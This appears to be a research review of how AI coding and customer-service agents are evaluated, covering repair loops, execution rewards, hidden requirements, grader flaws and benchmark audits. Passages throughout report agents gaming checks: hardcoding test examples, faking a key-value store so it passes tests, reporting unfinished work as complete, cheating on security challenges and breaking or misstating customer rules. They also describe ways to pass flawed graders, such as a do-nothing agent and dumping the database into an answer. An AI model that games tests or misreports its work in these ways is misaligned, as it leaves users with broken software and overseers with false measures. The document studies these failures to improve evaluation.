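Retrying doubles the share of right answers, but it also doubles the gap between execution and correctness, from 30 points to 60. It adds three silent failures for every two additional right answers. If crashes do no harm, retrying is worthwhile only when a silent failure does less than two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good.

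In this model, 40% of the programs that run are correct, however many attempts the system gets, so a wider gap doesn't mean that the programs have become less reliable. Execution was a poor measure of correctness from the start, and the pressure to run without errors hasn't made it a worse one, so this isn't a case of Goodhart's law. A fall in the 40% would be more worrying, but even that could happen for two different reasons.

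One is the selection effect described earlier, in which harder tasks start to run. Suppose that on the easy half of the tasks, 40% of attempts are right, 40% are silently wrong and 20% crash. On the hard half, no attempts are right, 20% are silently wrong and 80% crash. The averages for a first attempt are the same as before (20% right, 30% silently wrong and 50% crashing). If crashes are retried without limit, half of the easy tasks and none of the hard ones end up right, or 25% overall. The share of running programs that are right has fallen from 40% to 25%.

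The other reason is that repairs can damage programs. Suppose all the tasks are alike, but after a crash the system edits its program until it runs, often by removing whatever caused the error. If only one in ten of the edited programs is correct, the total is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1, which is again 25%. The overall rates are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing repaired and unrepaired programs on the same tasks.

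### Why error messages stop helping

Real repair loops differ from blind retrying because the model sees what went wrong. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, explain why this advantage runs out. In their experiments a language model turns a problem into a formal specification, which a solver then runs. The solver's feedback is:

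feedback = an error report, if the run fails; nothing, if the run finishes

In the silent region, neither a correct specification nor a wrong one produces an error report, so the model has no feedback to tell them apart. A loop that relies on error reports can repair a crash, but it stops as soon as the output runs, even if the output is wrong.

How useful error messages are depends on how many failures are crashes. Vaccarino and colleagues counted the crashes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three kinds of problem. In the logic problems, the solver works out whether a conclusion follows from some premises. In the constraint problems, it looks for values that meet a set of requirements, and sometimes for the best such values. The planning problems describe a starting position and a goal.

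| Problem | Outputs | Correct | Did not run | Ran but wrong | Share of failures that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 5,020 | 3,932 | 131 | 957 | 88% |
| Constraint | 346 | 126 | 134 | 86 | 39% |
| Planning | 600 | 413 | 0 | 187 | 100% |

If every logic specification that failed to run became correct, accuracy would rise only from 78% to 81%, while on constraint problems the same change could raise it from 36% to 75%. Consistent with this, when Vaccarino and colleagues let models repair only outputs that had failed to run, accuracy rose by 10.7 points on constraint problems and hardly changed on the other two problem types.

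Of the 187 planning failures, 116 came from faulty benchmark items, which left out the robots' positions and reversed the relations between floor tiles. The models were therefore at fault less often than the table suggests. The other 71 failures also ran without an error, so the share of failures that ran without one is still 100%.

Blind retrying would have helped little with the logic problems either. Sonnet made three separate attempts at each of 500 hard problems, and the outcome differed between attempts on only 7. The retry calculation assumes independent attempts, so it is too optimistic for a model that makes the same mistake each time.

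### Asking a model to review its own work

When the solver reports no errors, a developer can still ask the model to look for mistakes. Vaccarino and colleagues tested this with four models on five benchmarks. For each specification that ran, they called the model once to list possible errors and again to rewrite the specification. Self-review broke 1,006 of the 8,559 correct specifications (11.8%), more than it fixed.

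False alarms are the main reason. On the logic problems, self-review reported a fault in every wrong specification but also in 90.6% of the correct ones, so its reports gave little information about which specifications needed changing.

Vaccarino and colleagues' own system, DRAGO, replaces the model's assessment with fixed checks that need no reference answer. For a logic problem, it tests whether the premises contradict each other. For a planning problem, it compares the number of objects in the text with the number in the specification, and tests whether the goal is reachable. The model then rewrites the specification to fix a specific fault. DRAGO keeps the new version only if it runs, has fewer detected faults and passes tests designed to catch fixes that only weaken the problem.

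DRAGO broke 110 of 8,528 correct specifications, or 1.3%. Its checks raised false alarms on 42.6% of the correct logic specifications, but its rule for accepting changes rejected 94.6% of the rewrites that would have broken a correct answer. Without this rule, DRAGO's accuracy was 5.1 points lower on logic problems. However, adding the rule to self-review improved accuracy by only 1.1 points on average, so good checks mattered more than the rule.

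Averaged across the benchmarks, self-review was about 4 points more accurate than no repair, and DRAGO was about 13 points more accurate. But self-review's gain came from constraint problems, where many specifications had crashed and the model also received the solver's error messages. DRAGO can also miss errors, because its checks may not detect a missing requirement if the specification still runs normally.

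### Compiler feedback in the Lean experiment

The study of Lean translations discussed earlier tests the effect of pressure to run without errors more directly. Zhang and colleagues tested their GPT-5.2 agent with every combination of three tools: drafting, search and compiler feedback. With compiler feedback, a run ended the first time Lean accepted the statement, much as in the retry model. The agent was also prompted to check the statement's meaning before finishing, but the software didn't enforce this.

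The table shows how many of the 227 statements compiled and how many were faithful according to the study's two language-model judges.

| Other tools | Compiled, without and with feedback | Faithful, without and with feedback | Faithful among compiled, without and with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 → 203 | 45 → 127 | 83% → 63% |
| Drafting | 65 → 207 | 56 → 122 | 86% → 59% |
| Search | 109 → 189 | 80 → 132 | 73% → 70% |
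| Drafting and search | 121 → 198 | 84 → 131 | 69% → 66% |

Compiler feedback alone nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but it also increased the number that compiled and were unfaithful from 9 to 76. The share of compiling translations that were unfaithful rose from 17% to about 37%.

The retry model predicts part of this change. If the faithful share had stayed at 83%, about 169 of the 203 compiled statements would have been faithful and 34 unfaithful. The agent produced about 42 fewer faithful statements than predicted. Either the statements that compiled only with feedback were harder to translate, or some repairs lost part of the meaning.

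Longer runs produced faithful translations less often. Across the four set-ups with feedback, the share of runs with a faithful translation was 83% for one or two steps, 63% for six to nine, 42% for 13 to 18 and 11% for 19 to 24. The last group probably includes most of the runs that never compiled, because a run without a pass usually continues to the 24-step limit. This pattern is consistent with both explanations, because harder statements need more steps and more steps give the agent more chances to remove something important.

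Difficulty probably explains only part of these failures. For 34 of the 67 statements that compiled with all three tools but failed the judges' test, the same model produced a faithful translation with some other combination of tools. The model could therefore translate these 34 faithfully, though some of the successes may have been luck, since the other combinations gave it seven more chances.

Compile rate can mislead a developer who is choosing between designs. For example, adding the search tool to compiler feedback reduced the number of statements that compiled from 203 to 189, but the number of faithful ones rose slightly, from 127 to 132, and the number of unfaithful ones fell from 76 to 57. The agent also ran the compiler 29% less often. Looking up the right definition may have reduced its need to change the statement until the errors stopped.

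A developer who selected by compile rate would instead have chosen drafting with feedback, which compiled the most statements (207). Among the four set-ups with feedback, it produced the fewest faithful translations, though by margins small enough to be due to chance.

### Repairs that delete hypotheses

A repair can make a statement compile but change its meaning. Suppose the theorem is that every prime number greater than 2 is odd, and the Lean draft uses the wrong name for "prime". Correcting the name and deleting the condition that the number is prime both make the draft compile, but only the first keeps the theorem intact. If the condition is deleted, the statement becomes that every whole number greater than 2 is odd, which is false for 4.

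Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, say that compiler-only repair often works by deleting a theorem's hypotheses (its conditions) or making them trivial. They don't report how often this happens, but they do compare translations before and after compiler feedback, using 300 competition problems and up to five rounds.

They tested a one-step translator and a four-step one. Their system, Sage, adds a second kind of feedback to the four-step version by having a language model rate the meaning of each draft and suggest corrections. A different model then judged each final statement four times, and a statement passed only if the model approved it every time.

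| Translator and feedback | Compiled | Compiled and faithful | Faithful among compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, none | 73.0% | 54.3% | 74% |
| One step, compiler | 96.0% | 74.3% | 77% |
| One step, compiler and meaning | 97.3% | 76.3% | 78% |
| Four steps, none | 68.0% | 52.7% | 77% |
| Four steps, compiler | 95.0% | 75.0% | 79% |
| Four steps, compiler and meaning (Sage) | 96.0% | 77.3% | 81% |

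In these tests the translators also had a written solution to each problem. Compiler feedback widened the gap between the first two columns by 3 points for the one-step translator and 5 for the four-step one, but the faithful share didn't fall. This is close to what the retry model predicts, and it is evidence that compiler-only repair doesn't often cause damage the judge could detect.

Without the solutions, the results were worse. Compiler feedback raised the four-step translator's compile rate from 62.0% to 95.7%, but raised the rate of faithful translations only from 29.7% to 42.7%. Among translations that compiled, the faithful share fell slightly, from 48% to 45%. Adding feedback on meaning raised the rate of faithful translations to 50.3%, while the compile rate fell to 94.7%. All of these faithfulness rates are probably too low, because the judge's instructions favoured statements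 that contained the answer, and this translator was designed to leave the answer open.

The two Lean studies may have reached different results because their systems started from different compile rates. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced Lean code that compiled for only 24% of Zhang and colleagues' textbook statements, so feedback added many statements that it had previously failed to translate. The one-step translator in the Sage study already produced compiling code for 73% of its problems. The Sage agent also had fewer rounds in which to alter a statement, which may have contributed. Neither study isolates the effect of either difference.

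Feedback on meaning raised the pass rate on Sage's own tests much more than it raised acceptance by the independent judge. Sage keeps revising a statement until it compiles and the rating model approves it. For the four-step translator, adding this feedback raised the share of statements that passed both tests from 74.7% to 93.7%, but the share that the independent judge accepted rose only from 75.0% to 77.3%. The gap between the two shares grew from 0.3 to 16.4 percentage points. The one-step translator showed the same pattern.

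This looks like Goodhart's law in the strict sense, because a score that had agreed well with an independent one stopped doing so once it became the target. The rating model may have been especially likely to accept bad translations because the same model wrote them and could misinterpret a problem the same way both times. The independent judge also makes mistakes, so the 16-point difference is only an approximate measure of how many bad translations the rating model accepted.

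### Repaired and unrepaired programs on the same task

In *ArrivalBench*, Kothari (2026) made the comparison that can separate the effects of difficult tasks from those of damaging repairs. Eleven models wrote data pipelines, which are programs that take in new records and update a table, such as a list of daily revenue. Each model had up to three turns per program. After each turn, software ran the program on a fixed set of data and reported any error or difference from the expected table. The turns ended early if the program passed.

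About 80% of the programs passed the fixed test on the first turn. Kothari then ran all the final programs under other conditions, for example with records that arrived late or twice. Of the programs that had passed on the first turn, 47.7% failed at least one of these further tests, compared with 69.5% of those that had needed a repair. This difference could suggest that repairing programs to pass a test makes them fragile.

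Most of that difference disappeared when Kothari compared programs by the same model for the same task. In the 163 model-task combinations with both repaired and first-turn programs, the difference was 0.2 points (95% confidence interval −6.6 to 6.6). The repaired programs had mostly come from harder tasks. A second analysis used a statistical model to adjust for differences between tasks and estimated the effect of repair at 5.0 points (0.5 to 9.6). Repair may therefore do a little harm, but the effect is much smaller than the raw difference.

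This result doesn't rule out greater harm from repair that only checks whether the code compiles. Kothari's loop compared the contents of the table, so a repair that deleted an important calculation would usually have failed the test, but a compiler would have accepted it. Comparing a model's first-draft and repaired Lean translations of the same statement would also be useful.

### Errors that prevent wrong results

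Some crashes are useful because they stop a program from recording a wrong result. Kothari found a clear example among 200 pipelines that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote under one set of instructions. Only some of the pipelines had a safeguard, often a database rule that forbids duplicate entries, against recording a sale twice when it arrived twice in one batch.

| Programs | Number | Crashed | Silently wrong | Correct |
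|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the safeguard | 67 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Without the safeguard | 133 | 0% | 72% | 28% |

Selecting for programs that don't crash on this test would favour those without the safeguard, even though they were right less than half as often as those with it. This would reduce correctness as well as widen the gap between execution success and correctness. A repair loop could have the same effect if the model removed the rule that caused the error.

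Kothari found this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. But the link with silent failures was fairly consistent. Thirteen combinations of model and instructions had enough programs with and without the safeguard to compare. Programs with the safeguard had fewer silent failures in 12 of these combinations and crashed more often in 9.

### Training on execution rewards

Unlike retrying and repair, which change individual outputs, reinforcement learning changes the model itself by making rewarded outputs more likely in future. Successful execution is a tempting reward because it is easy to check. In the retry example, the 20% of attempts that are right and the 30% that run but give wrong answers would earn the same reward.

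Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. For a single task, the ideal result of such training is:

new probability of an output ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is about 0.46, so that each point of reward makes an output nine times as likely relative to one that earns nothing. Applied to the retry example, the formula gives these rounded results:

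| Reward | Runs | Correct | Runs but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| One point for running | 90% | 36% | 54% |
| One point for a correct answer | 81% | 69% | 12% |
| One point for each | 97% | 84% | 14% |

Rewarding execution alone has the same effect as retrying. The model gives more right answers, but the gap between its execution rate and its accuracy grows, and programs that run are still right 40% of the time. Rewarding correct answers produces an execution rate of 81% instead of 90%, but almost twice as many right answers. A developer who compared the two trained models by execution rate would choose the less accurate one.

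The formula also shows why trivial outputs are especially dangerous on hard tasks. Suppose 95% of a model's attempts at a task crash, 4.5% are trivial programs that run without doing the work, and 0.5% are right. After very strong training on execution, 90% of its outputs would be trivial and 10% would be right. Correctness would still rise from 0.5% to 10%.

Real training can do worse than this because a model applies what it learns on one task to others. If it is rewarded on hard tasks for deleting a troublesome step, it may start to delete steps on easier tasks that it used to get right. The correctness rate could then fall while the execution rate rises. The repair experiments above can't test this because they left the models unchanged. A training study could test it by measuring both rates on the same new tasks before and after training, without letting the model retry or see error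 messages.

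## Passing the final test without meeting the requirement

A developer who wants to reward correct answers needs a test of correctness. But every test covers a limited set of inputs and conditions, and a program can pass it without doing what its user needs. The test is then one more intermediate stage, and the chain formula needs another factor:

P(passes and meets the requirement) = P(passes the test) × P(meets the requirement | passes the test)

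A benchmark that relies only on the final test measures only the first factor. To estimate the second, researchers have to recheck the passing work by another method.

### Running a data pipeline again

Kothari designed ArrivalBench to do this for data pipelines, the table-updating programs in the repair experiment described earlier. In each of the benchmark's 40 tasks, the fixed test runs a program once on clean data. In real systems, records arrive in batches and can come late, out of order or more than once. According to the documentation for Kafka, a system for moving data between programs, messages are "never lost but may be redelivered".

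Once a model had finished a program, Kothari delivered the same records to it in several other ways. Some records came late, out of order or twice, or came again after a crash in the middle of a batch. In a backfill, old records came again along with others that had not yet arrived. The program passed this replay check only if, for every delivery:

final table = table calculated in one go from the complete set of records

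The right-hand side doesn't depend on how the records arrived, so any difference is the program's mistake. One program that passed the fixed test was supposed to add up three sales worth 425 in total and ignore repeats. Kothari repeated a sale worth 250, with these results:

| How the records arrived | Sales stored | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Each sale once | 3 | 425 |
| One sale repeated in a later batch | 3 | 425 |
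| One sale repeated within the same batch | 4 | 675 |

Before adding a sale, the program checks whether it is already in the database. This works if a duplicate arrives in a later batch. If both copies arrive in the same batch, neither is in the database yet, so the program adds both, overstating revenue by 59% without raising an error.

Each of the eleven models wrote five programs per task. Between 86% and 100% of a model's programs passed the single run, and ten models reached at least 97.9%. Kothari then calculated the silent failure rate, which is the share of passing programs that gave a wrong table under at least one of the other deliveries, leaving out programs that crashed. This rate ranged from 7.0% to 79.2% across the models.

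| Model | Passed the single run | Silent failures among those |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 99.2% | 73.7% |
| Codestral | 86.0% | 79.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5 are equal on the single run, although Sonnet's passing programs failed silently about seven times as often. When Kothari repeated the whole experiment, no model's rate changed by more than 5.9 points.

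Some of the highest silent failure rates reflect more ordinary mistakes. When clean records came in several batches, in order, only 61% of Codestral's passing programs and 68% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's still worked. Excluding the programs that failed this easier test lowers Qwen's silent failure rate from 73.7% to 57.6% but leaves GPT-5.6 Sol's at 7.0%.

The rates don't show how often AI-written pipelines fail in practice, because Kothari chose tasks that would expose these faults and ran everything on one database engine. ArrivalBench also counts discarding very late records as a failure, which is debatable because some real systems do this deliberately.

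The instructions didn't mention late or repeated records, so Kothari also tested whether people would allow for them. Four working data engineers wrote 19 programs for five of the tasks. Thirteen (68%) passed the single run, a lower share than for any model, but the engineers were unpaid and had no repair loop. Seven of the thirteen ran without crashing in the later tests, and four of those seven failed silently. On the same five tasks, the models' silent failure rates ranged from 0% to 68%.

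The engineers made different mistakes from the models. Their programs handled late records in 3 of 7 cases and duplicates in 6 of 9. On the full set of tasks, every model was better at handling late and out-of-order records than duplicates. Nineteen programs are too few to compare people and models fairly, but the results suggest that these unstated requirements aren't obvious even to people who do this work.

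### Missing requirements and unrealistic tests

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a more extreme example from a talk by the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent was working on a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made it about six times faster, and the new version passed its tests but no longer stored any data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each one on request.

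Stoica and his colleagues distinguish two gaps that can lead to this. The *requirement gap* is what people want but leave out of the written requirements. In this case, nobody had written that the store must keep whatever values users supply. The *model gap* is the difference between test conditions and real use, where "model" means a picture of the operating environment, not an AI model. The tests used predictable values, but real users may supply unpredictable ones.

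Fixing either the instructions or the test can leave a gap in the other. Even if the instructions had said that the store must keep every value, a program that ignored this requirement would still have passed. Random test values would have caught that program. But if nobody had thought to require that values survive a power cut, a program that kept them only in memory would still have passed.

Lorica's account is second-hand and describes a single case, so it doesn't show how often agents do this. It fits Goodhart's law in the strict sense. A store written by an engineer would almost certainly have stored data, so predictable test values were probably good enough until an agent was optimising for speed on those tests.

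Kothari closed much of the requirement gap by adding one paragraph to the instructions, which warned that data might come late, twice or out of order. The silent failure rate fell from 7.0% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 16.7% to zero for Opus 5, although with 40 tasks a true rate of up to about 7.5% remains possible. These two models could evidently handle such data but didn't always do so without a warning. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate fell only from 52.2% to 35.1%. The single run couldn't have measured any of this improvement, because nearly all the programs had passed it before the warning was added.

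Instructions can also leave new cases uncovered. The program that counted the 250 sale twice came from an experiment in which Kothari told the models to insert a record "only if it is not already present". Kothari had thought this instruction was complete, but it doesn't cover two copies of a record that arrive together. Sonnet 5's silent failure rate was 54.4% with the instruction, no better than without it.

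### Good scores on visible examples

Even when the instructions state a requirement, the tests available during development may not cover it. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agent received a full written description and two example cases to test its work on. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six unseen cases, some of which covered parts of the description that the examples left out. A language model scored each result from 0 to 100 against a list of requirements.

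Five models each attempted ten of these tasks. In 11 of the 50 runs, the agent scored at least 90 on the visible examples. Those 11 agents averaged only 9.9 on the unseen cases, no better than the average of 11.2 across all 50 runs. One of them had its two visible examples written into its code.

The fall from 90 to 9.9 probably overstates the effect of tuning to the examples, because the unseen cases also tested more of the description. Most of the failures were not silent. In 58% of the 270 recorded runs on unseen cases, the agent failed a basic validity check, nearly always because it crashed or ran out of time.

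Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison in five other tasks, where the visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. In these tasks, coding agents had to raise an existing agent's score on an established benchmark. Across 25 runs, the final versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the unseen ones. Part of this gap may have been due to luck, because the researchers kept whichever version scored best on the visible cases.

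In some runs the tuning seems to have done harm. Two DeepSeek models built agents that looked for keywords in a task and followed a prepared plan for that type of task. One agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones, and the other gained 8.1 and lost 15.2. At most one of these losses is statistically clear. If the losses are real, they illustrate Goodhart's law, since the tuning raised the score but made the agents worse.

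The clearest silent failures came from ten tasks that involved adding features to existing software. Of the 33 runs that delivered anything, 28 left out some required feature or didn't fully use it. In one run, a coding agent extended a documentation tool. The tool ran without errors on all six unseen cases and reported that its work was complete, but four of its five required kinds of output were empty every time.

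On two tasks, showing the coding agent two examples instead of none raised its average score on unseen cases by about 30 points. With four examples, the average on one task was no higher than with two, and on the other it was much lower, though each average came from only three runs. Wang and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, which may do better.

### Patches that maintainers would reject

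The people responsible for a software project, called maintainers, usually review each patch and decide whether to merge it into the official code. Automatic tests can't fully replace this review.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a study by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of these. They weren't told which patches came from a model.

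To allow for this strictness, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test score on average (35 without the adjustment), and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. Dividing by 0.68 is reasonable only if the maintainers were equally strict with human and AI patches.

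A rejected patch may still be correct, because maintainers could reject patches for poor quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions, as well as for failing to fix the bug or breaking other code. METR also notes that each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review. Many of the rejected patches might therefore have needed only another round of revision. On the other hand, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the share may be different now.

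The same problem had appeared in METR's *Research Update* (2025), which compared test results with a manual review of whether patches were ready to merge. Reviewers checked for missing functions, tests and documentation, and for poor formatting and code quality. A summary on the forum LessWrong, *METR Research Update*, reports that on 18 real tasks, agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but was hard to use without changes.

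Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has turned this kind of review into a benchmark, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria based on their own projects. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

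One task asked for a function called `LOG_WARNING` to print every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user would have seen the right text, but the patch failed a blocker. If someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each of these warnings would go there.

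Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds more criteria for thoroughness, which cover what an agent should work out from the instructions and the existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. The table shows some of the scores from its launch in October 2026.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
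|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 gave that model's score as 49.1%, the highest in its comparison.

The share of patches that a maintainer would merge can be higher than these scores but not lower, because a patch that clears every blocker earns at most 100% and all others earn zero. By Cognition's criteria, Opus 5.5 therefore produced a mergeable patch in at least 45.5% of its attempts. The lower scores in version 2.0 can't all be due to unstated requirements, since the tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average.

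Tests can also miss security faults. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports 170 confirmed insecure patches that had passed functional checks, out of 1,030 runs with GPT-4o mini, a much older model.

### Right results reached by breaking rules

An agent can reach the right final result even though it broke a rule or misled someone along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases in τ-bench, where an agent talks to simulated customers of an airline or an online shop and changes records in a database. The benchmark judges whether the agent completed the task.

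The researchers had GPT-5 check each conversation on six points:

- The agent's actions followed the company's rules.
- It described those rules accurately.
- It had done what it told the customer it had done.
- It reported prices, dates and other data accurately.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

The table compares the benchmark's success rates with the share of attempts that succeeded and also passed all six checks.

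| Model | Shop, reported success | Shop, all checks passed | Airline, reported success | Airline, all checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the setting. In the shop, Mistral ranked above Kimi by reported success but below it when the checks were included. Including the checks also made consistency much lower. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the shop tasks, but passed every check in all four on only 24%.

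Many of the violations were in what the agent said. An agent could, for example, give a customer the right refund while citing a rule that doesn't exist. Inaccurate statements about data and rules made up 55% of Mistral's violations in the airline tasks. GPT-5's most common violation in those tasks was taking actions that the rules didn't allow, which is more serious.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and agreed with the flag in about 94–95% of them. Most of the reported violations were therefore real, but reading only flagged successes couldn't reveal violations that GPT-5 had missed. The six-point gate also weights every violation equally, so a small misstatement disqualifies a success just as an unauthorised payment would.

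Cheating is a plainer case of a right answer that doesn't show the ability a benchmark is supposed to measure. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges for the company Dreadnode. When they weren't told not to cheat, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. All but one of the models cheated, and some had pass rates up to five times their legitimate rates.

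The strictest prompt, which threatened automatic failure, reduced the share of attempts with any cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating. Kouremetis contrasts these results with an earlier study of the same benchmark, which found cheating in only 3.4% of successful runs. Different models, tools and definitions of cheating could explain some of the gap.

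### When only the outcome matters

Someone who wants a flight changed may not care how the agent does it, and there is often more than one acceptable way. Strict checks on the agent's steps can therefore penalise good work. Cao and colleagues found a few airline cases in which τ-bench's task definition had left out a legitimate alternative.

A check on an agent's actions doesn't have to prescribe them, however. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) accept any sequence of actions as long as each one was possible when the agent tried it. For instance, an agent can't update a booking before it has the booking's identifier. In one test, GPT-5.4 followed an unchecked plan and succeeded on 94% of the tasks, but only 47% of its runs were free of invalid actions, so at least 47% of the runs succeeded despite an invalid action. When a second step checked the plan first, 94%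 of runs were free of invalid actions, though the success rate was no higher.

Whether such invalid actions matter depends on their consequences. If the software rejects a badly formed request and the agent corrects it, the user may lose only a second, but if the agent has already charged a card or sent a message, a later correction may not undo the harm. Judging by the outcome alone is reasonable when mistakes along the way have no lasting effects and the test covers everything the user cares about.

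Mathematics often meets these conditions. As Lorica explains, if Lean accepts a proof of the intended statement, the statement is true even if the argument differs from the one a mathematician wrote. But the difference still matters to anyone who wants to know whether the mathematician's argument is right, because Lean hasn't checked that argument.

Many objections to an agent's route are objections to outcomes that the test left out. If a customer comes away believing a false rule, that is a bad outcome even if the database is right. The `LOG_WARNING` patch also causes a problem, although only when someone changes the function. Testing more outcomes can solve this without rules about the route. ArrivalBench does so by running each program under several conditions and comparing only the final tables.

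How a model passed a challenge matters more when people use the score to predict how a system will do elsewhere. Dreadnode's 41.5% is an accurate pass rate, but a shortcut that works in a test may not exist on a real system. The legitimate rate of 26.1% is better evidence of the models' skill at this kind of work. It may be too low, because a model that cheated on a challenge might have been able to solve it honestly.

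## How reliable the graders are

The gaps between execution and correctness in the earlier sections are only as accurate as the graders that measured them. A grader makes the gap look too small when it accepts wrong outputs (false passes) and too large when it rejects right ones (false failures).

Suppose 90 of 100 programs run and 60 are correct, so the true gap between execution success and correctness is 30 points. A grader that wrongly accepts 15 programs will report a gap of 15 points, and one that wrongly rejects 6 will report 36. A plausible total is weak evidence that a grader works, because these two kinds of error can cancel out. A grader that wrongly accepts 6 programs and wrongly rejects another 6 will report the correct total of 60, even though 12 of its verdicts are wrong.

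### An agent that did nothing

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench had a serious problem with false passes. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned empty responses and took no action, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini-high passed 35%, according to Zhu's conference talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Princeton's leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* lists lower scores for some other models, including 20% for o3 and 16% for GPT-4.1.

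The grader accepted the empty responses because it compared the database at the end of a conversation with the database that a prepared list of correct actions would produce. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A correct agent looks up the ticket and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so the grader accepted both. These tasks made up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the shop set.

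A model that scored 35% wasn't necessarily less capable than an agent that did nothing. The do-nothing agent passed every task with a forbidden request and failed the rest, whereas the model might have changed some bookings correctly but granted some refunds it should have refused. The total score doesn't separate the ability to carry out allowed requests from the ability to refuse forbidden ones.

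In a few other tasks, the grader searched the agent's answer for a piece of text from the database, so an agent could pass by putting the whole database in its answer. Zhu and colleagues found that adding this trick let an agent score 40% without doing any real work.

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since repaired many tasks. Its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes correcting expected actions, clarifying ambiguous instructions and tightening grading criteria. But according to *When Should an Agent Refresh* (2026), the March 2026 release still grades airline tasks by the final state of the database and any required output. An agent that does nothing should therefore still pass any airline task where refusal is correct and the grader requires no particular output. The announcement doesn't give a new score for such an agent.

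A benchmark can include tasks that require no change without rewarding agents that do nothing. *SentinelBench* (2026), which tests agents that monitor software for long periods, has 20 tasks in which the awaited event never happens. An agent passes these tasks only if it is still working or monitoring when the simulation ends, so one that quits immediately fails. An airline benchmark could similarly require the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer why it can't give a refund.

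### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's two audits of coding benchmarks mainly found the opposite problem, tests that fail correct work. One audit found the faults mentioned earlier, in about 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, but it covered only the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

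OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, as with the function that had to be called `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the description. For example, one problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The description covered only one of them, so models that fixed that bug still failed the tests for the other two.

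OpenAI audited problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, and the audit provides little evidence about false passes. The faults it found, together with the leaked solutions described earlier, led OpenAI to stop reporting the score in February 2026.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but retracted this in July after auditing that benchmark too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways:

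- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken.
- Five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. This review classed 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken.

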